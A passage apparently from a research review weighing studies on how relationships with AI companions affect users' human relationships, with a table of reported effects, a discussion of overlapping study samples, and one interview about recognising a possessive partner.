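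| Practice for dealing with people | Interviews by Chen and Hiniker and in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* | Mostly by patient listening |
| Less stable human relationship | Willoughby and colleagues and Hakala, possibly with the same respondents | Unknown, and the instability may come first |
| Going back after a breakup | Five people in one study | Partly |
| Voicing anger early | One person | No |
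| Staying calm when others lash out | One person | No |
| Finding it harder to comfort others | One person | No, by constant validation |
| Wanting a more obedient partner | One person | No, by unconditional acceptance |
| Avoiding possessive partners | One person | Yes |

The samples in the first row may overlap. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly on RedNote, and Pang and colleagues studied a community there, so the same person could have taken part in both studies. Several other studies draw on Reddit. But the experiments recruited people who were not looking for a companion, and it is unlikely that they and the forum users independently made the same mistake.

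A single case can still show that a quarrel with an AI companion may teach someone something useful about people, as it did for the woman who learned to recognise a possessive partner. Her interview does not establish whether she will act on what she learned, because she was talking about someone she might date in the future.
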